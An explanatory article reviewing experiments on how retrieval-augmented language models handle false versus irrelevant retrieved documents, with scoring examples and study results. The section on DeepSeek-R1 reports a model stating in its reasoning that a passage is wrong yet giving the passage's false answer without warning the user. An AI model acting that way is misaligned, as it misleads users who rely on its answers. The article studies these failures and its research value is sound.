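# Whether language models cope better with misinformation than with irrelevant text in retrieved documents

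## The kinds of document compared and the ways an answer is scored

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step fetches documents, and a language model then answers a question with those documents in its input. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to produce more of it. Companies use RAG to answer questions from their own files, and chatbots that search the web work in much the same way. Some of the retrieved documents are false but plausible, and others have nothing to do with the question.

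One hypothesis is that misinformation does less harm than irrelevant text, because a false document is at least about the right subject and gives the model something to reason about, while an irrelevant one only takes up space. Testing this requires carefully defining what the documents contain and what counts as handling them well.

### From question to answer

Before anyone asks a question, the system's operator cuts a collection of documents into passages, often of a hundred to a few hundred words each. A separate, smaller model turns every passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that roughly represents what the passage is about. When a question arrives, the system makes an embedding of it too and scores each passage by how well the two lists match. A common score is the dot product, calculated by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Many systems also run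 a keyword search, which is better at catching names and product codes, and merge the two rankings. A slower model called a reranker, which processes the question and a passage together, may then reorder the best candidates.

The system puts the top few passages in the prompt with the question and an instruction, such as to answer from the passages and say so when they lack the answer. When the model replies, it can draw on both the passages and what it retained from training, and the two can disagree.

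A standard retrieval pipeline does not check whether a passage is true. The search step measures how similar a passage is to the question, so a passage that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge matches a question about that bridge just as closely as one that gives the right year. False text enters a collection through honest mistakes, outdated facts, and people who put it there on purpose.

A passage can also resemble the question without containing the answer. The text may have been split just before the sentence that matters, or the collection may not hold the answer at all, and a system set to return five passages will still return five. Wholly unrelated text is less likely to be retrieved, because the search step selects against it. In experiments, researchers usually add such text by drawing passages at random, so these tests often show how a model handles input that a reasonable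 search engine would seldom produce.

### Four kinds of document

The passages below relate to the question "In what year did the Kestrel Bridge open?", to which the right answer is 1932. The bridge and the passages are invented.

| Kind | What it is | Sample |
|---|---|---|
| Correct document | Contains the right answer | "The Kestrel Bridge opened to traffic in May 1932. Its two steel towers stand on granite piers." |
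| False document | Is on the topic and supports a wrong answer | "The Kestrel Bridge opened to traffic in May 1947. Its two steel towers stand on granite piers." |
| Related distractor | Resembles the question but lacks the answer, and need not contain anything false | "The Kestrel Bridge carries about 40,000 vehicles a day. The city repainted its towers in 1978." |
| Unrelated document | Has no bearing on the question | "Sourdough rises because wild yeast ferments the flour. Most bakers feed their starter once a day." |

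Papers often call the correct document the gold document and a related distractor a hard negative. An adversarial document is a false one written to mislead the model. It might repeat a wrong date, such as 1947, several times and cite a city archive that does not exist.

Unlike the two documents below it in the table, the false document offers a complete answer, with a year next to the words "Kestrel Bridge opened". The related distractor also contains a year, 1978, but a careful reader can tell from the passage that this is the date of a paint job. Nothing in the false document shows that its year is wrong, so a model needs outside knowledge to reject it, either from training or from another passage, whereas it only needs to understand the question to reject the sourdough text.

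Some passages are hard to classify. A passage might truthfully report that another Kestrel Bridge, in another county, opened in 1951. It makes no false claim, so it counts as a related distractor, but a model that overlooks the county will answer 1951, with as much apparent support as the false document gives to 1947. A true figure from the wrong year is also a related distractor and can mislead a model in the same way. A passage that was accurate when written but is now out of date counts as a false document if the question is about the present.

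Researchers have not agreed on names for these kinds of document. Some use "noise" only for text drawn at random, while others use it for almost anything unhelpful in the input, including factual errors and misspellings. "Distractor" often means a high-ranking passage without the answer, but some authors also use it for random documents and irrelevant chat history. Others define how distracting a passage is by how much it keeps the model from declining to answer. In multiple-choice tests, the distractors may be the wrong options rather than documents. "Adversarial" can refer to a text that an attacker wrote, an ordinary passage in which a script has swapped the answer, or a method of training on several kinds of bad passages. "Unrelated" sometimes describes passages that are on topic but uninformative, which the table above lists as related distractors.

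Two studies can seem to contradict each other when they tested different texts. If one team finds that noise does little damage and another finds that it ruins the answers, the first may have inserted passages on an unrelated topic and the second passages that give the wrong year. Readers can find out by checking how each team made its documents rather than relying on the word "noise".

### What "reasons better" could mean

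The claim that models reason better with misinformation than with irrelevant text can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may be evidence against another.

The plainest reading of "coping better" with misinformation is that the model gives more correct answers when the bad documents are false than when they are irrelevant. Accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, measures this. Most users would care about accuracy, though presumably also about what the model does on the remaining questions.

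"Coping better" might instead mean that the model makes more use of a false document than of an unrelated one. It can find the relevant sentence in a false document, extract the year and build a fluent reply around it, which it can't do with a passage on sourdough. The usual measure is the adoption rate, the share of questions on which the model gives the wrong answer that the false document supports. A high adoption rate shows that the model can locate and repeat what is in its input, but it also means that the model often gives the user a wrong answer. The adoption rate has no direct counterpart for an unrelated document, since such a document supports no answer that the model could adopt.

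The most ordinary reading is that the intermediate steps are sounder, meaning that the model compares dates, notices a conflict with what it already knows, weighs the source, and draws a conclusion that follows. Final answers are a poor test of this. A model may answer 1932 because it recognized that the false document was wrong or because it ignored all the documents. It may also correctly judge a passage irrelevant and still give the passage's answer. Researchers therefore have to examine the steps themselves, or ask the model to judge each document separately and compare those judgments with its answer. The length of the reasoning does not show whether it is sound, because a model should dismiss the sourdough passage in half a sentence but may discuss a false document at length and still answer 1947.

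### One hundred questions, scored three ways

Even on the simplest reading of the question, the choice of score can decide the result, because a model can be right, be wrong, or abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. In an invented example, a model is asked the same 100 questions twice, once with false documents and once with unrelated ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy | Accuracy among attempted answers | Score at +1 right, −1 wrong |
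|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False documents | 40 | 50 | 10 | 40% | 44% | −10 |
| Unrelated documents | 35 | 5 | 60 | 35% | 87.5% | +30 |

The model's accuracy is higher with the false documents, 40 to 35, but its other two scores are much better with the unrelated ones. It attempted only 40 answers with unrelated documents and got 35 right, while it attempted 90 with false documents and got more than half wrong.

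Accuracy doesn't capture this because a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so guessing can only raise the score. Accuracy among attempted answers rewards declining too much, since a model that answers one easy question correctly and declines the other 99 would score 100%. The score in the last column avoids both problems, but it requires a judgment about how heavily to penalize wrong answers.

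That judgment can be made explicit by giving a right answer 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −k. If the model has a probability p of being right, answering earns p − k(1 − p) on average, which is above zero only when p is greater than k/(k + 1). A penalty of 1 suits a user who wants an answer whenever it is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 4 suits one who wants an answer only above 80% confidence, and at that penalty the false documents score −160 and the unrelated ones +15. The two conditions tie where 40 − 50k equals 35 − 5k, at k = 1/9, and the false documents score higher only when the penalty is smaller than that. Few people who look up facts would consider a wrong answer less than a ninth as bad as a right one is good, or accept answers at little more than 10% confidence.

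A tester also has to decide which replies count as right. If the model is told to answer only from the documents, and none of them contains the correct answer, it should abstain. Under a strict version of that rule, a model that ignores the false document and recalls 1932 from training fails, even though its answer is true. It would pass under a rule that accepts the true answer from any source. If the prompt also includes a correct document, abstaining is a mistake under either rule. Some tests accept any reply that contains the right answer, so "sources give both 1932 and 1947" would pass.

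### Why every comparison needs a baseline

Measuring the effect of the documents requires a no-retrieval baseline, which is the model's score on the same questions with no documents supplied. Suppose that in the invented example the baseline is 60 right answers, 25 wrong answers and 15 abstentions. With the unrelated documents, the model gave 25 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones, because it abstained much more often. With the false documents, it gave 20 fewer right answers, and its wrong answers doubled from 25 to 50. If a right answer scores +1 and a wrong one −1, the baseline score is +35. The unrelated documents lower it by 5 points and the false ones by 45.

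The baseline matters even more when the figures come from different sets of questions. A model might get 40 questions right with false documents on a set where its baseline was 70, and 35 right with unrelated documents on a harder set where its baseline was 36. The false documents would have lowered its score by 30 and the unrelated ones by only 1, even though its raw accuracy was higher with the false documents.

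Adoption rates need the same correction. If a model wrongly answers 1947 for the bridge's opening without any documents, it will give the same answer with a false document containing that date, so the document did not cause the error. Researchers therefore often count adoption only on questions that the model answers correctly without documents. The table below divides the 100 invented questions in that way and shows how the model answers each group when given a false document.

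| | Right | Gave the false document's answer | Other wrong answer | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 questions the model gets right without documents | 40 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| 40 questions it does not | 0 | 30 | 5 | 5 |

The adoption rate is 45% over all the questions and 25% (15 out of 60) on those the model could already answer. The lower figure is the better measure of how often a false document overturns what the model knows, but it excludes the other 40 questions. On those, the model abstained 15 times without documents and only 5 times with false ones, so at least 10 abstentions became wrong answers. People tend to use retrieval systems for questions that a model cannot answer from memory, so these 40 may matter most in practice.

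## Experiments that replace one kind of bad document with another

The most direct test of the hypothesis has a model answer the same questions with false documents and then with unrelated ones, keeping everything else the same, and uses a run with no documents as the baseline. Few researchers have done this. More often they have compared random text with related distractors, or false passages with related distractors, so readers have to infer from separate experiments how false documents compare with unrelated ones. The averages mostly go against the hypothesis, but one result from a 2024 experiment favors it for two of the four models tested.

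### NoisyBench: random documents and hard negatives

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Lost in the Noise*. Their benchmark, NoisyBench, combines eleven existing datasets. SealQA, MultihopRAG and Musique test question answering from documents. BBEH-Mini, AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond test logic, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. BBQ tests for social bias, and two sets of multiple-choice questions test for signs of self-awareness and a survival instinct. In the last two datasets, both from TauBench, the model uses software tools to handle retail and airline customer requests.

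Each question comes in four settings, with 2,766 examples in each. The question appears alone, after random documents, after random chat histories, or after a hard negative (a related distractor). For the random-document setting, Lee and colleagues drew 100 encyclopedia-style passages per question. In one example, a physics question about energy levels follows passages on religion in Thailand and on a fictional salvage consultant.

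The test covered seven reasoning models from 2025, which are language models trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The first three columns of figures below are ordinary averages of the eleven scores. The last two are the percentage losses that Lee and colleagues report, which use a different kind of average.

| Model | Nothing added | Random documents | Hard negatives | Reported loss, random | Reported loss, hard negatives |
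|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 80.2 | 74.2 | 57.0 | 9.0% | 38.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 73.3 | 67.3 | 54.2 | 7.6% | 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 75.8 | 64.3 | 57.1 | 25.3% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 75.4 | 65.6 | 59.8 | 15.1% | 30.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 63.5 | 54.4 | 40.5 | 15.2% | 40.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 62.7 | 49.0 | 40.3 | 22.6% | 43.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 48.5 | 36.2 | 26.8 | 64.2% | 80.6% |

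All seven models' scores fell more with hard negatives than with random documents, whether averaged by the harmonic mean or the ordinary mean, but the size of the drop depends a good deal on which mean is used. Lee and colleagues use the harmonic mean, which divides the number of scores by the sum of their reciprocals, so one very low score pulls the average down sharply. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 0.8 on the retail tasks with hard negatives, which accounts for most of the "up to 80%" drop reported in the paper's abstract. The same model's ordinary mean falls by about 45%.

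The scores are also more forgiving than one might assume. On most of the datasets, Lee and colleagues use pass@k, an estimate of the chance that at least one of k sampled replies is right. If a model gives n replies and c of them are right, then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Where a dataset had no established k, they used 8. A model that gives eight replies and gets one right then scores full marks on that question, so a document could turn seven of the eight replies wrong without lowering the score. A user who asks once would probably see more damage from both kinds of text than the table shows. The main results also count only right answers, which hides whether the others were errors or abstentions.

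### What the hard negatives contain

NoisyBench bears on misinformation only if its hard negatives contain false statements, and most of them should contain none. For the datasets outside the retrieval group, Lee and colleagues had Gemini-2.5-Pro write the hard negatives. They told it to write long text that echoes the surface details of the question, typical pitfalls or near-miss reasoning, and to leave out any information that would alter the right answer or "make a different answer correct". In the terms used here, these hard negatives are related distractors.

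BBQ shows how such a passage can act like a false document even without stating a wrong answer. Many of its questions mention two people, give too little information to tell them apart, and then ask which has some trait, so the right answer is that nobody can tell. One question says that Noor Al-Mutairi and Miguel Aguilar refused to sign a school permission slip and asks who strictly obeys their husband. The hard negative contains invented stories about the pair. In the printed reply, the model finds a story in which Noor listens to a man named Omar and accepts his view, takes Omar to be her husband, and answers "Noor". This effect may be why BBQ produced some of the largest gaps in the table. DeepSeek-R1-0528's score fell from 93.0 to 87.0 with random documents and to 33.7 with hard negatives.

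Lee and colleagues misdescribe this result in their text. They blame random distractors for DeepSeek-R1-0528's fall to 33.7 and Gemini-2.5-Pro's fall from 94.0 to 60.5, and they conclude that random content with no harmful intent can make a model misbehave. But their table lists the scores of 33.7 and 60.5 under hard negatives. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 90.0 with random documents, so the evidence that random text causes misbehavior on BBQ is much weaker than they suggest.

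For the three retrieval datasets, Lee and colleagues instead used the hard negatives that the datasets already contained. Some of this text contains false or conflicting claims. In one example, the question is who has won the Grammy for album of the year most often. The added text opens with an online comment that Taylor Swift now has the most wins, with four, but a later passage lists the engineer Serban Ghenea as the most frequent winner, with five. This is closer to misinformation than anything the generating prompt allowed. The losses on these datasets were often severe. Gemini-2.5-Pro scored 87.3 on Musique with nothing added, 85.0 with random documents and 37.4 with hard negatives. Lee and colleagues do not say whether they kept the correct documents in the input when they added the distractors, so these scores may come from inputs that mixed good and bad text.

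### Where random documents did more harm

Many individual results go in the opposite direction from the averages. Across the 77 combinations of seven models and eleven datasets, the model scored higher with hard negatives than with random documents in 21, lower in 53, and the same in three. The table below shows some of the larger reversals.

| Model | Dataset | Nothing added | Random documents | Hard negatives |
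|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | MultihopRAG | 70.0 | 41.0 | 63.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | TauBench, airline | 53.5 | 26.0 | 38.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Survival instinct | 84.7 | 49.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | GPQA-Diamond | 66.7 | 39.9 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | GPQA-Diamond | 71.0 | 51.6 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | GPQA-Diamond | 30.0 | 17.4 | 27.4 |

Only two of the 21 reversals come from the retrieval datasets. They are the MultihopRAG result in the table and a two-point gap for Gemini-2.5-Flash on SealQA. The hypothesis matters most for retrieval, and nearly all the retrieval results go against it.

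On the science questions in GPQA-Diamond, all three of the smaller models did better with hard negatives than with random documents, by 9 to 21 points, while the four larger models did slightly worse, by 0.2 to 3 points. In a separate set of runs, the model listed as Qwen3-30B-A3B also did better with hard negatives, scoring 50.9 compared with 42.3 for random documents, but Qwen3-4B did slightly worse, scoring 20.8 compared with 22.5.

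One possible explanation is that a small model may lose track of a question that follows a hundred assorted passages. Another is that on-topic text keeps a model on the right subject. Lee and colleagues print a reply to the question about energy levels in which the model cites "the context provided" for the fact that the width of a spectral line depends on how long the state lasts. Answering the question requires this fact, and the model picks the correct option. They do not print the context itself, but if it was a hard negative, it gave the model useful information.

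NoisyBench's filtering was meant to remove any distractor that might help a model. A language model checked that each hard negative left the question intact, and then that it neither contained nor implied the right answer. The filtering removed 2.7% of the examples. The benchmark therefore can't show that misleading text helps a model. Neither random documents nor hard negatives raised any of the 77 scores above its level with nothing added, so a reversal in NoisyBench only means a smaller loss.

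Length alone probably doesn't explain the main result. The kinds of distractor differ in length, and most run to more than 12,000 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model processes). But when Lee and colleagues mixed the kinds while holding total length constant, mixtures with hard negatives hurt performance more than the one without them. Across six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), robustness improved with size, but the two largest performed almost identically.

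### A short irrelevant passage in an economics exam

Even short distractors can do harm. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) gave 38 language models sixty graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with and without a "red herring", a passage that looks relevant but is not needed to solve the problem and does not change the right answer. The passage was typically 37 words long, and the problem typically 226. The experiment had no search step. Each model answered every version five times, which gave 45,402 scored replies.

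Adding a red herring lowered accuracy from 0.622 to 0.491 when the prompt asked for an explanation, and from 0.552 to 0.436 when it did not. Asking for an explanation therefore raised accuracy but did not narrow the gap. Allowing for differences between models and between problems, Akimitsu estimates the loss at 12.3 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.7. Thirty-seven of the 38 models did worse with the red herring. The exception, Claude Sonnet 4, gained 0.2 points, well within its margin of error. Models that reason by default lost about as much as models with no reasoning mode.

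This experiment also measured the intermediate steps, which matters for the claim that models "reason better" with one kind of text. The models were asked to explain their answers, and a separate model compared each explanation with a worked solution. The share of replies with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%, while the share whose final answer followed from the steps shown barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. The models seem to have reasoned consistently from a wrong starting point. This is easy to do in microeconomics, because a solver must first decide which case applies, such as whether a budget limit binds, and the rest of the calculation depends on that choice.

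So an irrelevant passage can badly corrupt a model's reasoning if it looks relevant. Akimitsu did not test false passages, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have been worse. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025) compares models' answers to health questions when they are given helpful documents, harmful documents or deliberately untrue "Liar" documents. All three models agreed with the established medical answer most often with helpful documents and least often with Liar documents. These results and the economics results can't be used together to rank the two kinds of text, because the questions and the models differ.

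### An older result that partly favors the hypothesis

In *How Easily do Irrelevant Inputs Skew the Responses of Large Language Models?*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) varied how closely an irrelevant passage resembled the question. They first recorded each model's answer from memory. Then they added one passage and asked the model to choose between its original answer, a wrong answer suggested by the passage, and "I'm not sure".

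For a question about where the basketball player Julius Erving was born, the unrelated passage describes another man's life in Baltimore. The related passage, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, might describe a game Erving played in Baltimore or a charity event there. Such related passages fall between a related distractor and a false document, because they invent links between Erving and the wrong city but don't say he was born there.

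Wu and colleagues report how often each model chose the wrong answer and how often it was unsure. The columns headed "Kept answer" below give the remaining share, which should be how often the model kept its remembered answer. The figures are percentages for PopQA, a set of questions about people, places and works.

| Model | Unrelated: misled | Unrelated: unsure | Unrelated: kept answer | Related: misled | Related: unsure | Related: kept answer |
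|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 8.2 | 9.0 | 82.8 | 15.0 | 9.2 | 75.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5 | 72.3 | 22.2 | 22.5 | 28.3 | 49.2 |
| Gemini Pro | 5.3 | 74.2 | 20.5 | 10.3 | 45.3 | 44.4 |
| Llama2-7B | 72.2 | 5.6 | 22.2 | 83.5 | 0.9 | 15.6 |

The related passage misled every model more often than the unrelated one did, and Wu and colleagues conclude that related text is the greater danger. But GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini Pro kept their own answer more than twice as often when shown the related passage. When shown an unrelated passage, these two models gave no answer to about three questions in four, including many they had answered before seeing it.

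Whether that counts as coping better depends on k, the penalty for a wrong answer. If the remembered answers were all correct, GPT-3.5 Turbo scores 22.2 − 5.5k with unrelated passages and 49.2 − 22.5k with related, misleading ones. It scores higher with the misleading passages until k reaches about 1.6, and Gemini Pro does so until k reaches about 4.8. At a penalty of 1, a user would therefore have been better off with the misleading passages. Some of the remembered answers were presumably wrong, which would make the advantage smaller.

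This is the best support for the hypothesis in any of these experiments, but it comes from models released in 2023, and GPT-4 Turbo, the strongest of the four, did not show the effect. On a second set of questions, GPT-4 Turbo kept its answer equally often (79.3%) with both kinds of passage. The advantage arises because unrelated text made two models unusually likely to choose an "I'm not sure" option, and it has little to do with reasoning about the false content.

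### False passages in front of DeepSeek-R1

Outright false passages produce a much sharper contrast. In *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology*, Marjanović, Patel and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. For each question, they had a small OpenAI model write a false passage supporting a one-word wrong answer and a true passage that was on topic but did not help answer the question. They gave these passages, and the original correct ones, to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and to DeepSeek-V3, the model it was built from.

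| | Gave the correct passage's answer | Gave the false passage's answer | Said "I don't know" with the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69% | 78% | 93% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70% | 78% | 94% |

Both models repeated the answer from a false passage more often than the answer from a correct one. The scoring method could produce this gap even if the models were no more likely to accept false text. It checked whether the reply contained the reference answer, and a one-word answer made up for the experiment is easier to match than a real answer that a model may phrase in several ways.

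For a user who wants the truth, DeepSeek-R1 did much worse with false passages than with irrelevant ones. This can be scored by counting +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. With false passages, the model gave 78 wrong answers, so it would score −56 even if its other 22 answers were all right. With irrelevant passages, it abstained on 94 questions, so its score would be between −6 and +6.

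DeepSeek-R1 can identify a passage's error in its written reasoning and still give the false answer. One question is where a traveler crosses the Arctic Circle in Norway, and the false passage puts the crossing at Oslo. DeepSeek-R1 writes that Oslo lies at about 59°55′ north, that the Arctic Circle lies at about 66°33′, and that the real crossing is near the Saltfjellet mountains. It then reasons that the question is based on the passage and answers "Oslo". In another example, a false passage describes veins as carrying blood away from the heart. The model gives the correct biology and states that the passage is wrong, but still answers "away".

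The model reasons well about misinformation, in the ordinary sense of the word, when it compares a claim with what it knows and finds the mistake. But it then treats the task as reading comprehension and gives the user a wrong answer with no warning. Marjanović and colleagues describe this as faithfulness to the user's input, which is a reasonable name if the user wants a summary of the passage, but someone looking up a fact would see it differently.

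The prompts complicate the comparison, because Marjanović and colleagues print two and don't say which went with which kind of passage. The first is an instruction to answer the question "given the following passages". The second adds an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the passages do not contain the answer. If only the irrelevant passages came with the second prompt, its wording could account for much of the 94%. If every passage came with it, the model could still answer from a false passage and comply, because a false passage does contain an answer. Either way, the model followed its instructions fairly well, and neither prompt included an instruction to check whether the passages were true.

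The experiment also lacks a no-retrieval baseline, so it can't show how many of the 78 wrong answers replaced correct ones the model would have given without retrieval. The "irrelevant" passages were also on topics related to the questions. The one for the Arctic Circle question describes Norway's fjords, its Viking history and the midnight sun. Text on an unrelated subject should be even easier to ignore, though NoisyBench's results are a reason not to assume this for large amounts of such text.

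DeepSeek-R1 did write longer replies when the passages were irrelevant, averaging 1,311 tokens compared with 219 for false passages. Most of the extra text was in replies that ended in "I don't know". In one published example, the model repeatedly reconsidered an unhelpful passage before giving the right answer from memory, which helped the user but would fail a test that requires answers to come only from the passage.

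### Moving the passages into the reasoning

If a model can spot a false claim and still repeat it, where the claim appears might matter. In *Injecting External Knowledge into the Reasoning Process Enhances Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tried putting the retrieved passages in the section where a reasoning model writes its intermediate steps instead of in the user's prompt, a method they call Passage Injection. Reasoning models often catch mistakes in their own steps, so the researchers suspected that a model would examine a passage more critically if it appeared to be part of those steps.

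The experiments used three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model. The score was F1, which combines precision P (how much of the reply is in the reference answer) and recall R (how much of the reference answer is in the reply) as 2PR/(P + R). With five passages from an ordinary keyword search, the averages over four datasets were as follows.

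| Model | No passages | Passages in the prompt | Passages in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.39 | 32.45 | 40.30 |
| Qwen3-14B | 30.85 | 36.29 | 41.31 |
| Qwen3-32B | 31.45 | 40.56 | 43.41 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 30.17 | 42.63 | 43.84 |

Retrieval helped on average, but on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of questions that need several facts, it lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 38.23 with no passages to 31.66 with the retrieved passages in its prompt. Passage Injection raised the score to 40.00.

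Tang and colleagues ran two further tests to find out which kinds of bad documents the method helps with. In one, they gave the model three randomly drawn passages per question. In the other, they gave it a passage in which they had replaced the correct answer with another item of the same type, such as a different country. In their example, a passage places Northern Ireland in the United States. The model repeats the error when the passage is in the prompt but corrects it when the passage is in the reasoning.

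Passage Injection improved scores in both tests, and more so with the false passages. The distilled model gained less than the Qwen3 models. Tang and colleagues describe false passages as the more challenging kind, but their results do not show which kind is harder, because they tested random passages on questions from four datasets and false passages on questions from a fifth. A model might do worse on the fifth for reasons unrelated to the passages. The larger gain with false passages does suggest that some of the damage comes from how a model treats a passage, and that a model given a reason to doubt a false passage can recover more than a model distracted by a random one.

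### False and random documents on the same questions

The comparison that comes closest to testing the hypothesis used older models. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) added a sixth document to the five that a search had returned for each question, then counted how many of the model's previously right answers stayed right. They let the model reply "unanswerable" and counted that as right when none of the five documents contained the answer. Ren and colleagues (2023) had instead used a separate checking step to see whether models could recognize questions they could not answer.

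On such questions, adding a random sixth document did less harm than adding one that Park and Lee call adversarial. GPT-4o-mini, the most recent of the models, kept 92.9% of its correct answers with the random document and 84.6% with the adversarial one. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model kept 74.6% and 49.3%, respectively. All seven models in this test did better with the random document on both sets of questions.

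The label "adversarial" is misleading here, though. For a question about the first Nobel Prize in Physics, the added document says that Jesse Douglas received the first Fields Medal, a prize in mathematics. Douglas did receive one of the first two Fields Medals, so the passage is a related distractor written specifically for the question.

Park and Lee tested false documents separately, using passages that supported a wrong answer to the question itself. Usually, the search had also found a correct document. GPT-4o-mini kept 74.8% of its right answers to the Natural Questions queries and switched to the false document's answer on 16.1%. With a random document and a slightly different prompt, it had kept 97.3% of its right answers to questions that the retrieved documents could answer. The 22-point gap is approximate because the prompts differed, but it is large enough to indicate that false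 text was not easier to handle.

Swapping documents measures how much harm each kind does once it is in the input, but the harm to a working system also depends on how often each kind is retrieved. Search engines often return related distractors but seldom return unrelated text, so results with random documents may apply more to long or cluttered inputs than to ordinary searches. False documents may be rarer than related distractors in most collections, but a single one can be enough to change an answer, even when a correct document is also in the input.

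## Experiments that add bad documents beside a correct one

When the input includes a correct document, a model only has to find the answer and repeat it. Researchers can then add bad documents and count how many answers become wrong. In the best-known experiment of this kind, related distractors lowered accuracy substantially, while random documents sometimes seemed to raise it. If random text did help, it would be very hard to defend the hypothesis that models cope better with misinformation than with irrelevant text. In a 2026 replication, however, most of the apparent benefit came from the prompt and the length limit on replies. In other teams' experiments, false documents lowered accuracy far more than unrelated text did.

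### Random documents that seemed to help

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2024), in *The Power of Noise*, took 10,000 questions from Natural Questions and cut Wikipedia into about 21 million passages of 100 words. They put the correct passage in the prompt alongside either related distractors from the top search results or randomly chosen passages. A reply counted as right if it contained any of the accepted answers.

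The table shows the percentage of right answers from four small models when the correct passage came last, next to the question.

| Model | No documents | Correct passage alone | With 8 related distractors | With 8 random passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2 (7 billion parameters) | 11.2 | 56.4 | 37.5 | 56.1 |
| MPT (7 billion) | 12.1 | 21.5 | 19.4 | 29.1 |
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 4.9 | 44.4 | 34.2 | 42.6 |
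| Falcon (7 billion) | 10.8 | 43.3 | 24.2 | 37.0 |

All four models did better with random passages than with related distractors. It is less clear whether random passages helped. MPT gained almost 8 points, while Falcon lost 6. Phi-2 gained about 2 points from two random passages but lost that gain when more were added. Llama2 fell to 48.6% with one random passage and rose above its starting score only with six or more, reaching 58.6% with 14.

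The benefit also depended on the order of the passages. Llama2 scored 35.3% when the correct passage was at the start of the list, with 14 random ones between it and the question, and 33.7% when the correct passage was in the middle. Unrelated text could therefore lower this model's score by more than 20 points.

Cuconasu and colleagues report in the paper's abstract that random documents improve accuracy by "up to 35%". That figure is a relative gain from a separate test on ordinary search results, which did not always include a correct passage. Llama2 answered 18.7% of the questions correctly with four search results and 25.3% with 15 random Wikipedia passages added, a rise of 6.6 percentage points. Adding Reddit posts instead raised the score to 27.9%, and adding strings of random words raised it to 26.3%.

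Random words contain no information about the question, so their effect must have come from something other than their content. Cuconasu and colleagues suggested that the extra text changes the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how much each part of the input influences the next word. They found that the entropy of attention, a measure of how evenly it is spread, tripled when they added random documents, but they called their explanation unproven. Some increase is expected with any longer input, because attention has more text to spread over.

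### Repeating the experiment with a better prompt

Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (*The Powerless Noise*, 2026) first repeated the original experiment and got nearly the same results. Llama2 scored 56.47% with the correct passage alone, 42.84% with one related distractor, and 58.71% with 14 random passages, again with the correct passage nearest the question. They then found that many of the wrong answers had little to do with whether the model could find the right one.

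Three features of the set-up lowered the score even when the model had only the correct passage:

- The software stopped every reply after 15 tokens. For a question about the origin of the surname Mora, one reply used up its tokens announcing which document contained the answer and never reached the word "Spanish".
- The prompt asked for an answer of at most five tokens and told the model to reply "NO-RES" if no document contained one. Models sometimes used this option when the answer was there, or added it to an answer they had already given.
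- The prompt had no chat template. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. Without those markers, a model may treat the prompt as a piece of text to continue.

The resulting scores could be very misleading, as they were for Llama3, a newer model. In the original set-up, it got only 14.62% of the questions right with the correct passage alone, but 68.72% with 12 random passages added. Without the random passages, 73.6% of its replies were placeholders, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)", seemingly because it continued the prompt as if it were a blank form. Nearly all of these replies were wrong, and they made up about 85% of its errors. The random passages apparently broke this pattern, which raised the score without making Llama3 any better at reading the correct passage.

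Three other newer models did not have this problem, and random passages made them worse even under the original prompt. With 14 random passages added, Mistral fell from 75.9% to 72.4%, Falcon3 from 71.3% to 68.6%, and Qwen2.5 from 59.6% to 52.3%.

Mazuryk and colleagues then changed the set-up for Llama2 and Llama3 one step at a time. Each row below keeps the changes from the rows above it, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

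| Set-up | Llama2, correct passage alone | Llama2, 14 random added | Llama3, correct passage alone | Llama3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, 15-token limit | 60.91 | 61.03 | 14.62 | 67.93 |
| Chat template added | 9.10 | 22.87 | 67.53 | 35.15 |
| Limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.67 | 68.93 | 77.74 | 80.77 |
| Five-token and NO-RES instructions removed | 81.31 | 78.93 | 87.03 | 85.08 |

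The template alone made Llama2 much worse, because Llama2 began to write introductions that ran into the 15-token limit. The template stopped Llama3 from filling in blanks, but Llama3 then ran into the limit too, more often when there were random passages. Raising the limit fixed most of this, but Llama2 still appeared to gain 14 points from random passages. With the correct passage alone, more than half of Llama2's wrong replies contained "NO-RES". The benefit disappeared for both models only after Mazuryk and colleagues removed the "NO-RES" and five-token instructions.

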